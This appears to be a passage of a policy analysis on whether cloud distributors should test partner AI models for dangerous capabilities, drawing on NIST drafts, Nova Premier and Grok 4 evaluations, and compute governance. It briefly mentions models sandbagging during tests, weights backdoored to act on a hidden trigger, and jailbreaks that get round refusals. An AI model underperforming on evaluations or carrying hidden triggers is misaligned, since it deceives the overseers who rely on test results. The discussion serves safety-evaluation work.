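The partnership also gave Microsoft advantages that a distributor with an ordinary resale contract lacks. OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure, and in 2023 it said that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with no other company. The 2025 agreement left Microsoft with rights to the models' architecture, weights and fine-tuning code, which are much of what a serious test requires. Even so, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* questions whether Microsoft had full, real-time access, because Bing Chat did not run on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had refined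 with human feedback.

A joint board also works best with a single distributor. While it had exclusive rights, Microsoft could have kept a model off every rival cloud by refusing to approve it. OpenAI announced a partnership with AWS in February 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. To recreate the old arrangement now, OpenAI would need a board with each distributor, or one board where competing cloud companies would all see its unreleased products.

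### When selling a model amounts to releasing it

Bing Chat is the clearest case of a distributor making a release decision. Microsoft used it to release GPT-4 to the public in February 2023, weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. If the forum post is right about the version, Microsoft's model lacked some of the refinement in OpenAI's later release, so tests of OpenAI's finished version would not have fully covered it.

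Most partner models reach a platform in a more ordinary way, as when Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Foundry in early September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). Under the April agreement, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft therefore has priority but cannot veto a release. If it refused a model because of a test result, OpenAI could sell the model elsewhere, and determined customers could get it there.

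The distributor's decision matters even less for an open-weight model. When Microsoft hosted Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, anyone willing to accept Meta's terms could already obtain the weights. Microsoft turned on its content filters by default for the hosted copy, so an attacker would have preferred to download the weights and run the model privately.

A distributor's test could be useful even when customers can get the model elsewhere, though critics could call it pointless. Developers face the same problem, and their frameworks do not excuse them from testing because of it. A hyperscaler could test a partner's model first and then consider how much difference refusing to offer it would make, much as Google DeepMind's framework allows for its own models. The hyperscaler would also learn which models on its platform needed closer monitoring.

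### What "deploying" covers

Supporters can cite the text of the Seoul commitments, which include a separate duty about deployment. A company that trains no dangerous models could still break its commitment by deploying a dangerous model that another company trained.

The signatories did not define "deploy", but seven months earlier two of them had used the word in a wider sense that included offering a model another company had trained. In its reply to the British government, Microsoft referred to OpenAI's models "as deployed in Microsoft's offerings", and OpenAI wrote of decisions "by either party to deploy". The word probably still had this wider sense the following May, since no one mentioned a change.

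The undefined "their" is still the obstacle, but the promises cover systems as well as models, which helps supporters. Bing Chat, for example, was clearly Microsoft's system, even though OpenAI had trained the model inside it. On this reading, a hyperscaler must assess a product it builds on a partner's frontier model. The reading is weaker when the hyperscaler only lists the partner's model in a catalogue, although a supporter could say that a hosted service with the platform's own filters is also a system.

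Even the broadest reading of the commitments doesn't require a distributor to run threshold tests. The signatories promised to assess risks and, in AGORA's copy of the text, agreed that assessments should consider both internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The text supports a duty to reach a judgment about a partner model before selling it, but a distributor could read Anthropic's results, judge them sound and say that it had assessed Claude.

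### Whether a distributor makes a good second reader

A developer has reasons to test its own model leniently. It has spent heavily on training, its rivals are releasing their models, and its testers work for the people who want to launch. A distributor's staff do not answer to the developer's management, and they might try a method the developer missed. Their tests matter most when the developer has no threshold framework, as with some companies whose models Microsoft sells.

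Still, a distributor may be less cautious than the developer. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building its early model into Bing. OpenAI expected "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and Microsoft launched anyway. If that report is accurate, a rule that let the distributor decide would not have changed the outcome.

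Part of the problem is financial. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI will also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. A test that kept an OpenAI model off the market would therefore cost Microsoft money both as a seller and as a shareholder.

The 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft did not accept OpenAI's word because its exclusive rights depended on the declaration, and a false one would have cost it money. With a dangerous-capability threshold, both companies have the opposite incentive, because they can keep selling a model if the danger is missed.

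Independent testers don't have this conflict, and developers already use them. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI brought in outside experts to compare the model with search engines on questions relevant to weapons proliferation. They found that it could shorten research, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was "an insufficient condition for proliferation". It also gave early access to the model to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help.

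The best reason to involve distributors despite their conflict of interest is that they can at least keep a model off their own platforms, while an outside evaluator can report a bad result but normally can't stop a sale. They wouldn't have to run every test themselves, since a hyperscaler could refuse to list a model until an independent evaluator had tested it.

### The test teams that already exist

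A hyperscaler that wanted to run the tests itself could build on existing work. All three hyperscalers already test their own models, and since 2018 Microsoft has had an AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team is independent of the groups that build Microsoft's models and products.

In its 2023 reply, Microsoft promised that its red team would consistently test every generative AI product it classed as high risk, whoever had trained the underlying model. It also said it was preparing to bring in independent experts to test for dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cybersecurity, but only in new models "that may be trained by Microsoft".

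The limit had a practical basis in 2023 because the joint board already reviewed OpenAI's most capable models. Microsoft now sells models from many developers but has not announced a comparable board with any of the others. Its framework has kept the narrower scope. The testing team's expertise would carry over to partner models, but the team is used to working with unfinished versions, weights and the people who did the training, and it would often have much less access when testing a partner's model.

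## The view that distributors need a different kind of framework

On a third view, a distributor's duties should follow from what it controls. A distributor often has less access to a partner model than the developer does, but it usually signs up the customers, bills them and can cut them off. Amazon can't change how Anthropic trains Claude, but it decides whether to list Claude on Bedrock, who may use it there, how closely to monitor those users and how to guard the weights. A framework on this view would cover those decisions and leave most threshold tests to the developer. Unlike the developer-only view, it would still give the distributor duties about severe risks, though different ones from the developer's.

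### The American draft guidelines

The US government came close to adopting this division of work in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a second draft of voluntary guidelines numbered NIST AI 800-1. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) concerns people who deliberately use a powerful general-purpose model to cause harm, for example by building a weapon or attacking computer networks. It sets seven objectives:

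1. Identify the possible misuse.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

NIST addresses most of its advice to the company that first trains a model, because that company has "the most insight into model design characteristics, development process, and baseline capabilities". The developer-only view starts from the same premise. But NIST also lists tasks for eight other groups, from cloud companies to the general public, and a hyperscaler could belong to four of them. The examples in the table are interpretations, since NIST names cloud companies only in the first group.

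| Role in the draft | Example at a hyperscaler | What NIST suggests | Objectives it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Amazon storing Claude's weights for Bedrock | Protect the weights, and work with the developer so that protection matches the risk | 3 |
| Model hosting platform | Microsoft listing open models in its Foundry catalogue | Write terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for misuse and report it | 6 and 7 |
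| Distribution platform | A marketplace for AI applications | The same, plus safeguards around models that customers can use directly | 6 and 7 |
| Application developer or deployer | Microsoft building Bing Chat on GPT-4 | Start from the developer's information, then manage the risks of the particular product | All seven if necessary, especially 5 and 6 |

A threshold test would belong under the fourth objective, measuring risk. NIST explicitly directs outside evaluators and academic researchers to that objective, but not compute providers or hosting platforms. A company that only hosts a partner's model would therefore protect it, set rules for its use and watch for misuse, without measuring what the model can do.

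NIST does not explain this choice, but its account of misuse suggests a reason. Harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The risk also depends on the attacker's motives and resources, the product built around the model and society's defences. A threshold test estimates how much the model adds to the chain. A distributor may have evidence about the rest, such as who is asking, what they have asked before and whether several accounts are coordinated.

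In the draft, NIST also advises developers to ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse and report what they learn. It defines distribution channels to include access to a model through a cloud company's programming interface, which fits Bedrock well. Developers should in turn tell the rest of the supply chain how attackers might use a model and what downstream companies should do about it. If Anthropic knew that a certain pattern of chemistry questions was a warning sign, for example, it could tell Amazon what to look for.

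Nobody can monitor private copies of open-weight models. For these models, NIST suggests that developers work with hosting platforms to counter versions distributed to increase misuse. For example, Hugging Face could remove a copy that someone had trained never to refuse a request.

A hyperscaler would have several of these roles, and its duties would change from product to product. When Microsoft lists a partner's model in its catalogue, NIST suggests terms of service and monitoring. When Microsoft builds a chatbot on the same model, it should consider all seven objectives, including measurement. Under the role-based view, a distributor can therefore have some of the duties that supporters of distributor testing want, but only where it has changed how people use the model.

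### What happened to the draft

The advice for other companies was new in the second draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute received comments on the July 2024 version from more than 70 experts. It then expanded the material on the supply chain, kept developers as the main audience, and asked for further comments by 15 March 2025.

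NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft or formally withdrawn it. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, lists no step after that consultation closed. In a presentation on its AI work a year later, NIST (2026) listed three newer documents in the series, on automated evaluations, statistical models and monitoring after deployment, but not AI 800-1.

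The change of government is a likely reason. The draft was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the draft. The institute has also changed its name twice. Its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The remit does not mention companies that host other companies' models.

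Commenters had generally liked giving these companies a role. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the draft for including actors other than developers but wanted NIST to go further on documentation. It suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for how developers document their management of misuse risk, as they already had for describing models. A platform could ask for these documents without testing the models itself, and a developer's refusal to supply them would be informative.

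The group was more cautious about monitoring. It agreed that distribution channels may have an important role, but objected to methods that would let companies read users' conversations indiscriminately. It preferred techniques that show a company only anonymous, aggregated information. A distributor could learn from such data that people were using a model to plan cyberattacks, but the data would be less useful for identifying the customer to suspend. Some review of individual traffic is probably unavoidable for the most dangerous models, and AWS already allows it for Claude Fable 5.

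The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, asked NIST to add a practice for checking whether monitoring works. Companies would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they initially missed and why their safeguards failed, then share the lessons with others in the supply chain. This would be a useful duty for a distributor, because the number of accounts it has suspended doesn't show how many it missed. A distributor could also do this with its own data, which isn't true of a full threshold test.

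The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed the expanded guidance for the supply chain, but its first request was that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure the risk, as in a threshold framework. The draft did not recommend this even for developers.

### What a cloud company can verify

The academic version of the role-based view began with computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of it should have legal obligations in AI regulation. They would act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do when they check customers' identities and watch for money laundering. They would serve as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

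The researchers judged that providers could largely fill these roles with the tools they had in 2024, with some important exceptions. As securers, large providers could probably stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a well-resourced, state-backed group. Record keeping was easy because providers already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. As enforcers, providers could readily close a customer's account.

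Verification was harder. A provider could check who a customer was, estimate how much computing power the customer had used, and often tell whether the customer was training a model or running one. For example, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of connected AI chips in 2024 was probably training something large. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running on a research cluster. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

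However, a provider that did not look at a customer's code or data could not tell which model the customer was running or whether a developer had carried out a particular evaluation. The paper discusses "confidential computing", in which special hardware could let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

These limits explain why watching training runs reveals little about a finished model. The provider learns that a company has trained something large, and roughly how large, but not whether the model can help a novice make a weapon or whether its refusals withstand a determined user. Heim and colleagues describe compute as an imprecise guide, because better algorithms reduce the cost of training powerful systems. The company that sells a model also may not have hosted its training. When Microsoft sells a model trained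 on another company's servers, that other company holds any record of the training run.

The paper explicitly leaves out services that offer ready-made models, as Bedrock does, though the researchers add that the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate such services. Some of the roles would be easier to carry out there. Heim and colleagues thought that compute providers could not cut off a particular model without seeing what their customers were running. Amazon put the models on Bedrock itself and knows which is which, so it can withdraw one from every customer at once.

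The researchers also suggest that regulators could set thresholds for how a company deploys a model. Possible measures include the scale of deployment, the model's internet access and its ability to act with little supervision. A distributor could observe much of this, unlike dangerous capability, on its own service. For example, it could limit how widely it offers a powerful model until it has stronger monitoring. A company could adopt such limits under the Seoul commitments without waiting for a regulator.

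### New standards cover only security

Standards bodies have developed model protection further than the other duties. In June 2026 the European standards organisation ETSI published security requirements for platforms that host AI, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). Platforms must protect models while storing, moving and running them, isolate customers who share chips from each other, and store logs securely. ETSI also provides for a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of a model's development and training history. This record could help a distributor confirm that it had received the model the developer tested.

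The platform should also detect attacks on a running model, meaning attempts to extract sensitive information or compromise the model. This requirement protects the model from its users. Someone who simply asks the model for help with a pathogen is not attacking it in this sense, so a distributor could meet the requirement and still have no way to notice that person.

Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a 2026 NIST draft, open for comment until 25 September, that divides responsibility for security among data-centre operators, their tenants and model owners. Operators have the most responsibility. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but government contracts have included earlier NIST security publications and may include this one. Hyperscalers could then have a contractual duty to protect a partner's model weights while NIST's advice on monitoring how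 people use the model is still a draft.

Even the security duties are hard for outsiders to check. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* argues that cloud providers "operate without public accountability" in handling vulnerabilities in their systems, and calls for governments to require more transparency. A framework that a distributor wrote for itself would have the same weakness if only the distributor could check its compliance.

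### When a distributor would have to refuse a model

The main objection to the role-based view is that a list of duties may never require a distributor to reject a model. Suppose a partner's model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and its safeguards were easy to bypass. Microsoft could write strict terms of service, monitor customers, guard the weights and report every incident, and still sell the model. A threshold framework has faults, but it sets a point at which the company must stop.

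The NIST draft is open to this objection. NIST advises organisations to consider changing or delaying a deployment if they can't adequately manage its risk, but this advice comes under the fifth objective, and NIST does not point compute providers or hosting platforms to that objective. The third objective, which does apply to compute providers, includes advice to adjust or halt "further development" if the risk of theft grows, but only the developer can do that.

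But a framework that divides duties by role can still include a stopping point. Heim and colleagues use airlines as a comparison, and airlines must refuse boarding for specified violations. Their examples of enforcement include refusing to deploy an AI model that lacks a licence or breaks the rules. The provider checks whether the model has the required approval and, if it does not, can refuse on that basis alone.

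A distributor could make similar promises about its own work. For example, if a developer reported that its model had reached a biological-weapons threshold and was safe to offer only with filters and human review of suspicious conversations, Amazon could promise not to sell the model through any service where it could not provide both. To keep that promise, Amazon would have to test its filters and employ enough reviewers, but it would not need to run an uplift study with hundreds of participants. It could also refuse any frontier model whose developer would not show its test results.

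Such conditions would work best against a developer that has done no tests, since it would have nothing to show. They are much weaker against a developer that tested badly or chose a lenient threshold, because it could still produce the required documents. The paper's version relies on a government to issue licences and check compliance. Without a government doing this, the distributor must take the developer's word or find some other way to check it. Supporters of distributor testing can fairly say that this brings back the problem such testing was meant to solve.

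A second difficulty is that if a distributor's duties follow from what it controls, it can reduce them by choosing a form of distribution in which it controls less. A hyperscaler could move a partner's model from a managed service to the customers' own accounts, where it sees less of the traffic, and then say that monitoring is no longer its job.

The natural answer is that the distributor also controls the form of distribution. As a mitigation, NIST suggests limiting high-risk capabilities to less risky users and to settings that are easier to monitor. A distributor might therefore have a duty to offer the most dangerous models only where someone can monitor how customers use them. But it would need to know which models those are, so a role-based framework still depends on somebody's threshold test. Such a framework changes who has to run the test and what a distributor must do with the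 result.

The distributor's financial interests would also affect how strictly it applied its own conditions. Heim and colleagues single out companies that supply computing power to a developer and have close financial ties with it, naming Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They think such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and propose extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower protection scheme. They were writing about reports on computing power, but the same ties could lead a hyperscaler to accept weak evidence about its partner's model. If the distributor published its conditions for listing a model and its reasons for any exception, outsiders could at least see when it had broken its own rules.

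## What a distributor can find out about a partner model

To run a threshold test on a partner model, a distributor needs a version that will answer dangerous questions. Developers train the models they sell to refuse such questions, so a low score on the version customers use may mean only that the model declined to answer. The distributor can remove the refusals from an open-weight model itself, but it can run a valid test of a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, only if the developer agrees to provide a version without refusals.

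### What Amazon tested in Nova Premier

Amazon's evaluation of its own Nova Premier is an example of what a full test involves. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers the three areas in Amazon's framework: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. The evaluation combined automated benchmarks with tests that relied on human judgment in each area.

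For CBRN, the team started with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Premier correctly answered 84% of the test's 1,273 biology questions and 66% of its 408 chemistry questions, only two or three points more than the earlier Nova Pro. The gap was wider on laboratory work. Premier chose the right fix for a faulty procedure 48% of the time, compared with 34% for Nova Pro. On BioLP-Bench, which requires the model to find and correct the mistake in its own words, Premier succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 10% for Nova Pro.

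The firm Nemesys Insights then asked Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each response blind. Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 65% (78 questions) directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

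In the cyber tests, Premier did better than Nova Pro on questions about security but no better on forty capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program or system. Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to write malware that evades detection and find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software.

For automated AI research, the team used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. It also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model cooperated or competed. Automated judges flagged behaviour in 56% of the simulations, up from 33% for Nova Pro, but the team reviewed the flagged behaviour and found none that crossed a threshold. METR examined the transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks, rescored the solutions by hand, and found that each one either did not work or was much worse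 than the reference solution.

Amazon concluded that Premier was below all three thresholds and safe to release. The evidence for this is weakest for cyber, because some of the model's safeguards were on during the tests. In one challenge, a content filter stopped the model after it had outlined a working attack. Krishna and colleagues suspect that some of the other failures came from safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If so, the unchanged score on the challenges is weak evidence about what the model can do. The security staff's main finding, that Premier had "capable guardrails", also describes its safeguards rather than its underlying capability.

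METR noticed the same problem in the simulations and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards disabled. Amazon lists uplift studies among its methods, but the Nemesys biology test of Premier had no comparison group working without the model.

Even a developer with full access to its model can therefore run a test that is only partly valid. But almost every step consisted of sending prompts to the model and grading the replies, which a distributor could do with any partner model it sells.

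### How access changes the result

What a distributor would learn by repeating these tests depends on the version of the model it can use.

| Access | Parts of the test the distributor can run | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The public service, with safeguards on | Benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, but only on the protected product | Understates ability, often by a lot |
| A version with safeguards off | All of the same tests | Understates ability somewhat; overstates the danger of the protected product |
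| The weights | All of the same tests, plus fine-tuning towards a dangerous task | Can run either way, depending on the testers' effort and on what the fine-tuning adds |
| The training checkpoints | All of the above, plus tracking how abilities grew | Small for the finished model |

Refusals can lower a model's score enough to mislead a distributor about its ability. Nova Premier scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average 22.1%, according to Krishna and colleagues' later report on Nova 2.0 Lite. If a model with the same ability refused a third of the questions at random and refusals counted as wrong, it would score 20%, and a distributor would rank it below the experts. Testers could exclude refused questions, but a model probably refuses the most dangerous questions most often, and the test is meant to measure ability on those questions.

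A distributor can switch off some safeguards itself. Microsoft, for example, turns off its platform's content filters for several of its safety benchmarks. But a distributor cannot switch off refusals that the developer trained into the model, or filters that the developer runs on its own servers.

A high score on the public service is better evidence than a low one, because a model that gives dangerous help despite its safeguards would presumably give at least as much without them. The main reason to doubt a high score is that the model may have learned a public benchmark's answers during training. To avoid this, Nemesys left out questions that appeared word for word in WMDP. An uplift study on the public service would measure how much the product helps people who use it as sold. This is useful to a distributor, but the result could be out of date as soon as someone published a new jailbreak,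 a prompt that gets round a model's refusals.

Testing a version with its safeguards off removes most of this error, and the distributor could run every part of the Nova Premier evaluation on it. The results would overstate the danger of the product customers use, so the distributor would also have to test the safeguards, as Amazon does with its own models.

Some error would remain, and the distributor would find it hard to check. The developer might switch off its filters but leave some trained refusals in place. It might also supply an unfinished model. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the checkpoint, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and any later training could have added abilities. A model might also "sandbag", or perform below its ability during a test.

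A distributor with the weights would not have to rely on the version the developer chose to supply. The distributor could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, then train it on the dangerous task to test the limits of its ability. The results would then be limited mainly by the testers' skill and effort in eliciting that ability.

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error by teaching the model something it could not do before. The result is still relevant for an open-weight model, because an attacker could do the same training, but it matters less for a closed model that customers can't fine-tune. Having the weights would sometimes make little difference to an evaluation. For example, METR thought modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change its conclusion about Nova Premier's research ability.

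Training checkpoints add little to a test of the finished model. They could help testers tell whether a low score comes from refusals, by comparing the finished model with a version from before its safety training. Their main use is to allow testing before the developer's own staff start using the model, which matters for automated AI research. A distributor would not need checkpoints to find out how long that internal use lasted. When METR reviewed Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave it information that put an upper limit on the time between internal use and public release.

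### Grok 4 on Azure

The best-documented case of a distributor testing a partner's frontier model is Microsoft's review of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. xAI released the model on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Warren reported in The Verge (*Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, 2025) that the posts had caused alarm at Microsoft, which was about to launch Grok 4 on Azure.

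Microsoft had added earlier partner models quickly. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rushed to get R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, onto the platform, and Grok 3 arrived in time for a Microsoft conference in May. Microsoft's red team spent July attacking Grok 4, and one of Warren's sources called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then planned a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. Warren's account relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to give him a statement from a named spokesperson.

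After a short preview, Microsoft announced on 29 September that Grok 4 was generally available. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirmed that the preview had been private. Microsoft wrote in the announcement that it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design" and had put the model through safety tests and compliance checks. It turned its content filter on by default and warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

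Microsoft published the results only in general terms. Its catalogue entry for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), describes Grok 4 as "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly through Azure, because it had a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The entry reports no results on dangerous capabilities, such as whether Grok 4 could help a novice make a weapon or break into a network, and refers readers to xAI's model card for the system evaluations. The red team may have tested for such capabilities privately. The published evidence suggests that Microsoft checked for harmful content itself and relied on xAI to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

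During most of that testing, there was little published work to rely on. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. xAI removed the safeguards before testing for dangerous knowledge and found that the model "significantly exceed[s] human expert baselines" in biology. The model scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test through the API and 71% in the web version. In response, xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons. It did not report an uplift study.

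The two companies' results are more worrying together than separately. xAI found that the model had expert-level knowledge of virology, and Microsoft found that people could get round its refusals more easily than those of other models Microsoft sold. A distributor with a threshold for biological weapons would need both facts, but they would not establish that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

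The companies also seem to disagree about refusals. In xAI's tests, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. One likely explanation is that xAI's figures depended on safeguards outside the model. xAI found that the model refused far more harmful requests when its refusal policy was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Azure, customers are supposed to add safety instructions themselves. Microsoft may also have tested without xAI's filters. The results from a developer's tests of its safeguards therefore may not hold on another platform, and the distributor is in the best position to check.

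A distributor relying on xAI would also have had no test results for Grok 4's radiological or nuclear abilities. xAI did not test them because governments restrict the relevant information and it did not expect AI models to help much. Nemesys later found some radiological uplift from Nova 2.0 Lite, which scored less than half as high as Grok 4 on the virology test. That finding weakens the case for skipping radiological tests.

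Microsoft had a similar result with a later model. In *grok-4-20-reasoning*, its catalogue entry for Grok 4.20, Microsoft describes the model as "less safe" than others it sells directly and reports much higher jailbreak success rates. The harmful content it lists is hateful, sexual or violent material and the glorification of self-harm. Microsoft requires customers to use its filters and safety instructions but warns that these will "probably not mitigate all the risks". It still sells the model to everyone, and again leaves the subject of dangerous capabilities to xAI's model card.

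### Security scans and safety scores

Most partner models get less attention than Grok 4. Microsoft scans its "highest-visibility" models for hidden malware, known software vulnerabilities, signs of tampering and backdoors that would let a model run code or contact outside servers. Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, says the company's scanner runs similar checks on open models before they join Microsoft's curated collection. For DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and a red team probe the system.

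These scans protect the customer and the cloud company from malicious files, but they do not measure whether the model could help a customer cause harm. A model that gives excellent advice about pathogens could pass them.

Malware scans also miss some malicious models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes attackers who train a hidden behaviour into the weights, so that the model acts normally until it meets a particular trigger. The file contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. "Backdoor" can therefore mean either malicious code in the file or a hidden behaviour in the weights, and a model that passes a malware scan may still have the latter.

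The safety scores come closer to a threshold test. Microsoft publishes them, along with its method, for a selection of text models in its catalogue. Its main safety ranking uses HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful things, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The score is the share of prompts on which the model complies. Microsoft turns off its own filters for this test but uses no jailbreaks, so the score measures how readily a model helps someone who simply asks. A model that knew a lot about weapons would still score well if it always refused.

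Microsoft also reports scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that Amazon uses too. Microsoft averages the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity scores into one figure, which can hide a high score in one subject. It leaves its default filters on for this test, but they screen for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, not questions about pathogens or hacking, so they probably have little effect on the scores. Training a model to refuse such questions could still lower its score. Microsoft treats a high WMDP score as a warning, while a high score on ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark, raises the same model's quality ranking.

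WMDP also poorly distinguishes moderately capable models from very capable ones, as Amazon's and xAI's published scores for four models show.

| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | 82% | 11% | 15% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 82% | 24% | 29% |
| Nova Premier | 84% | 23% | 30% |
| Grok 4 (programming interface) | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The comparison is rough because the companies ran their tests separately, and xAI tested without safeguards and used only text questions. Even so, the models scored within five points of one another on WMDP but 45 points apart on the virology test. A distributor that looked only at WMDP would see little difference between Nova 1.0 Pro and Grok 4, although on the virology test Nova 1.0 Pro scored below expert virologists and Grok 4 scored nearly three times as high as they did.

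Liu (2025) introduced Microsoft's safety scores in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* as a way for customers to compare models, and warned that such benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is. The rankings also leave out specialised models, such as those for protein folding. Some of these could matter for biological risk, although a general test of language models would not suit them.

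The published checks cover much less than Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier. They include one of the benchmarks Amazon used but leave out long research tasks, attempts to build working malware, and expert grading of answers about weapons. Microsoft could add these for the few partner models that score highest, but it would still have to deal with refusals.

### What government testers get

Government institutes have often obtained the access that a distributor would need. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google,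 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five leading American developers were taking part.

CAISI can therefore test a model without its safeguards, the kind of access METR asked Amazon for in 2025. CAISI's announcement doesn't mention weights or training checkpoints. A distributor that launches a partner's model on release day must also receive it early, but may get only the version customers will use.

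Microsoft joined the agreement as a developer. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said the work includes tests of "Microsoft's frontier models", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The company announced a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These agreements let governments test Microsoft's own models but give Microsoft no right to test the models it sells for others.

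The British institute's ability to test unreleased models has depended on the US government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and had since dropped the request.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A distributor's commercial interest in a partner's model is a more direct conflict, but a government tester is not necessarily neutral either.

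Developers have reason to trust a government institute more than a cloud company, because an institute doesn't sell AI models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google all compete with the developers whose models they distribute. A version without safeguards would give a competitor's staff an unusually clear view of what the model can do. Temporary access on the developer's own servers would reduce the risk of theft, but the competitor's staff would still get that view.

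### Open and closed models

A distributor does not need to negotiate access to an open-weight model. When Microsoft hosts DeepSeek R1, it can fine-tune away the refusals, connect the model to tools and run as many uplift studies as it is willing to pay for. It can test as deeply as anyone outside DeepSeek. An attacker who downloads the model could do the same things, so the results apply directly to the risk. The distributor would normally lack only the training checkpoints and the developer's records of internal use.

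With closed models, the distributor's access depends on its agreement with the developer and on where the model runs. Amazon stores Claude's weights for Bedrock, which the deepest tests require. But storing the weights does not give Amazon the right to fine-tune them, and it would probably need Anthropic's consent to remove Claude's refusals that way. Microsoft has less access when it sells Anthropic's most powerful models, because Anthropic runs them on its own infrastructure. OpenAI once gave Microsoft much deeper access, through a shared safety board and rights to its models, but that came with an exclusive partnership.

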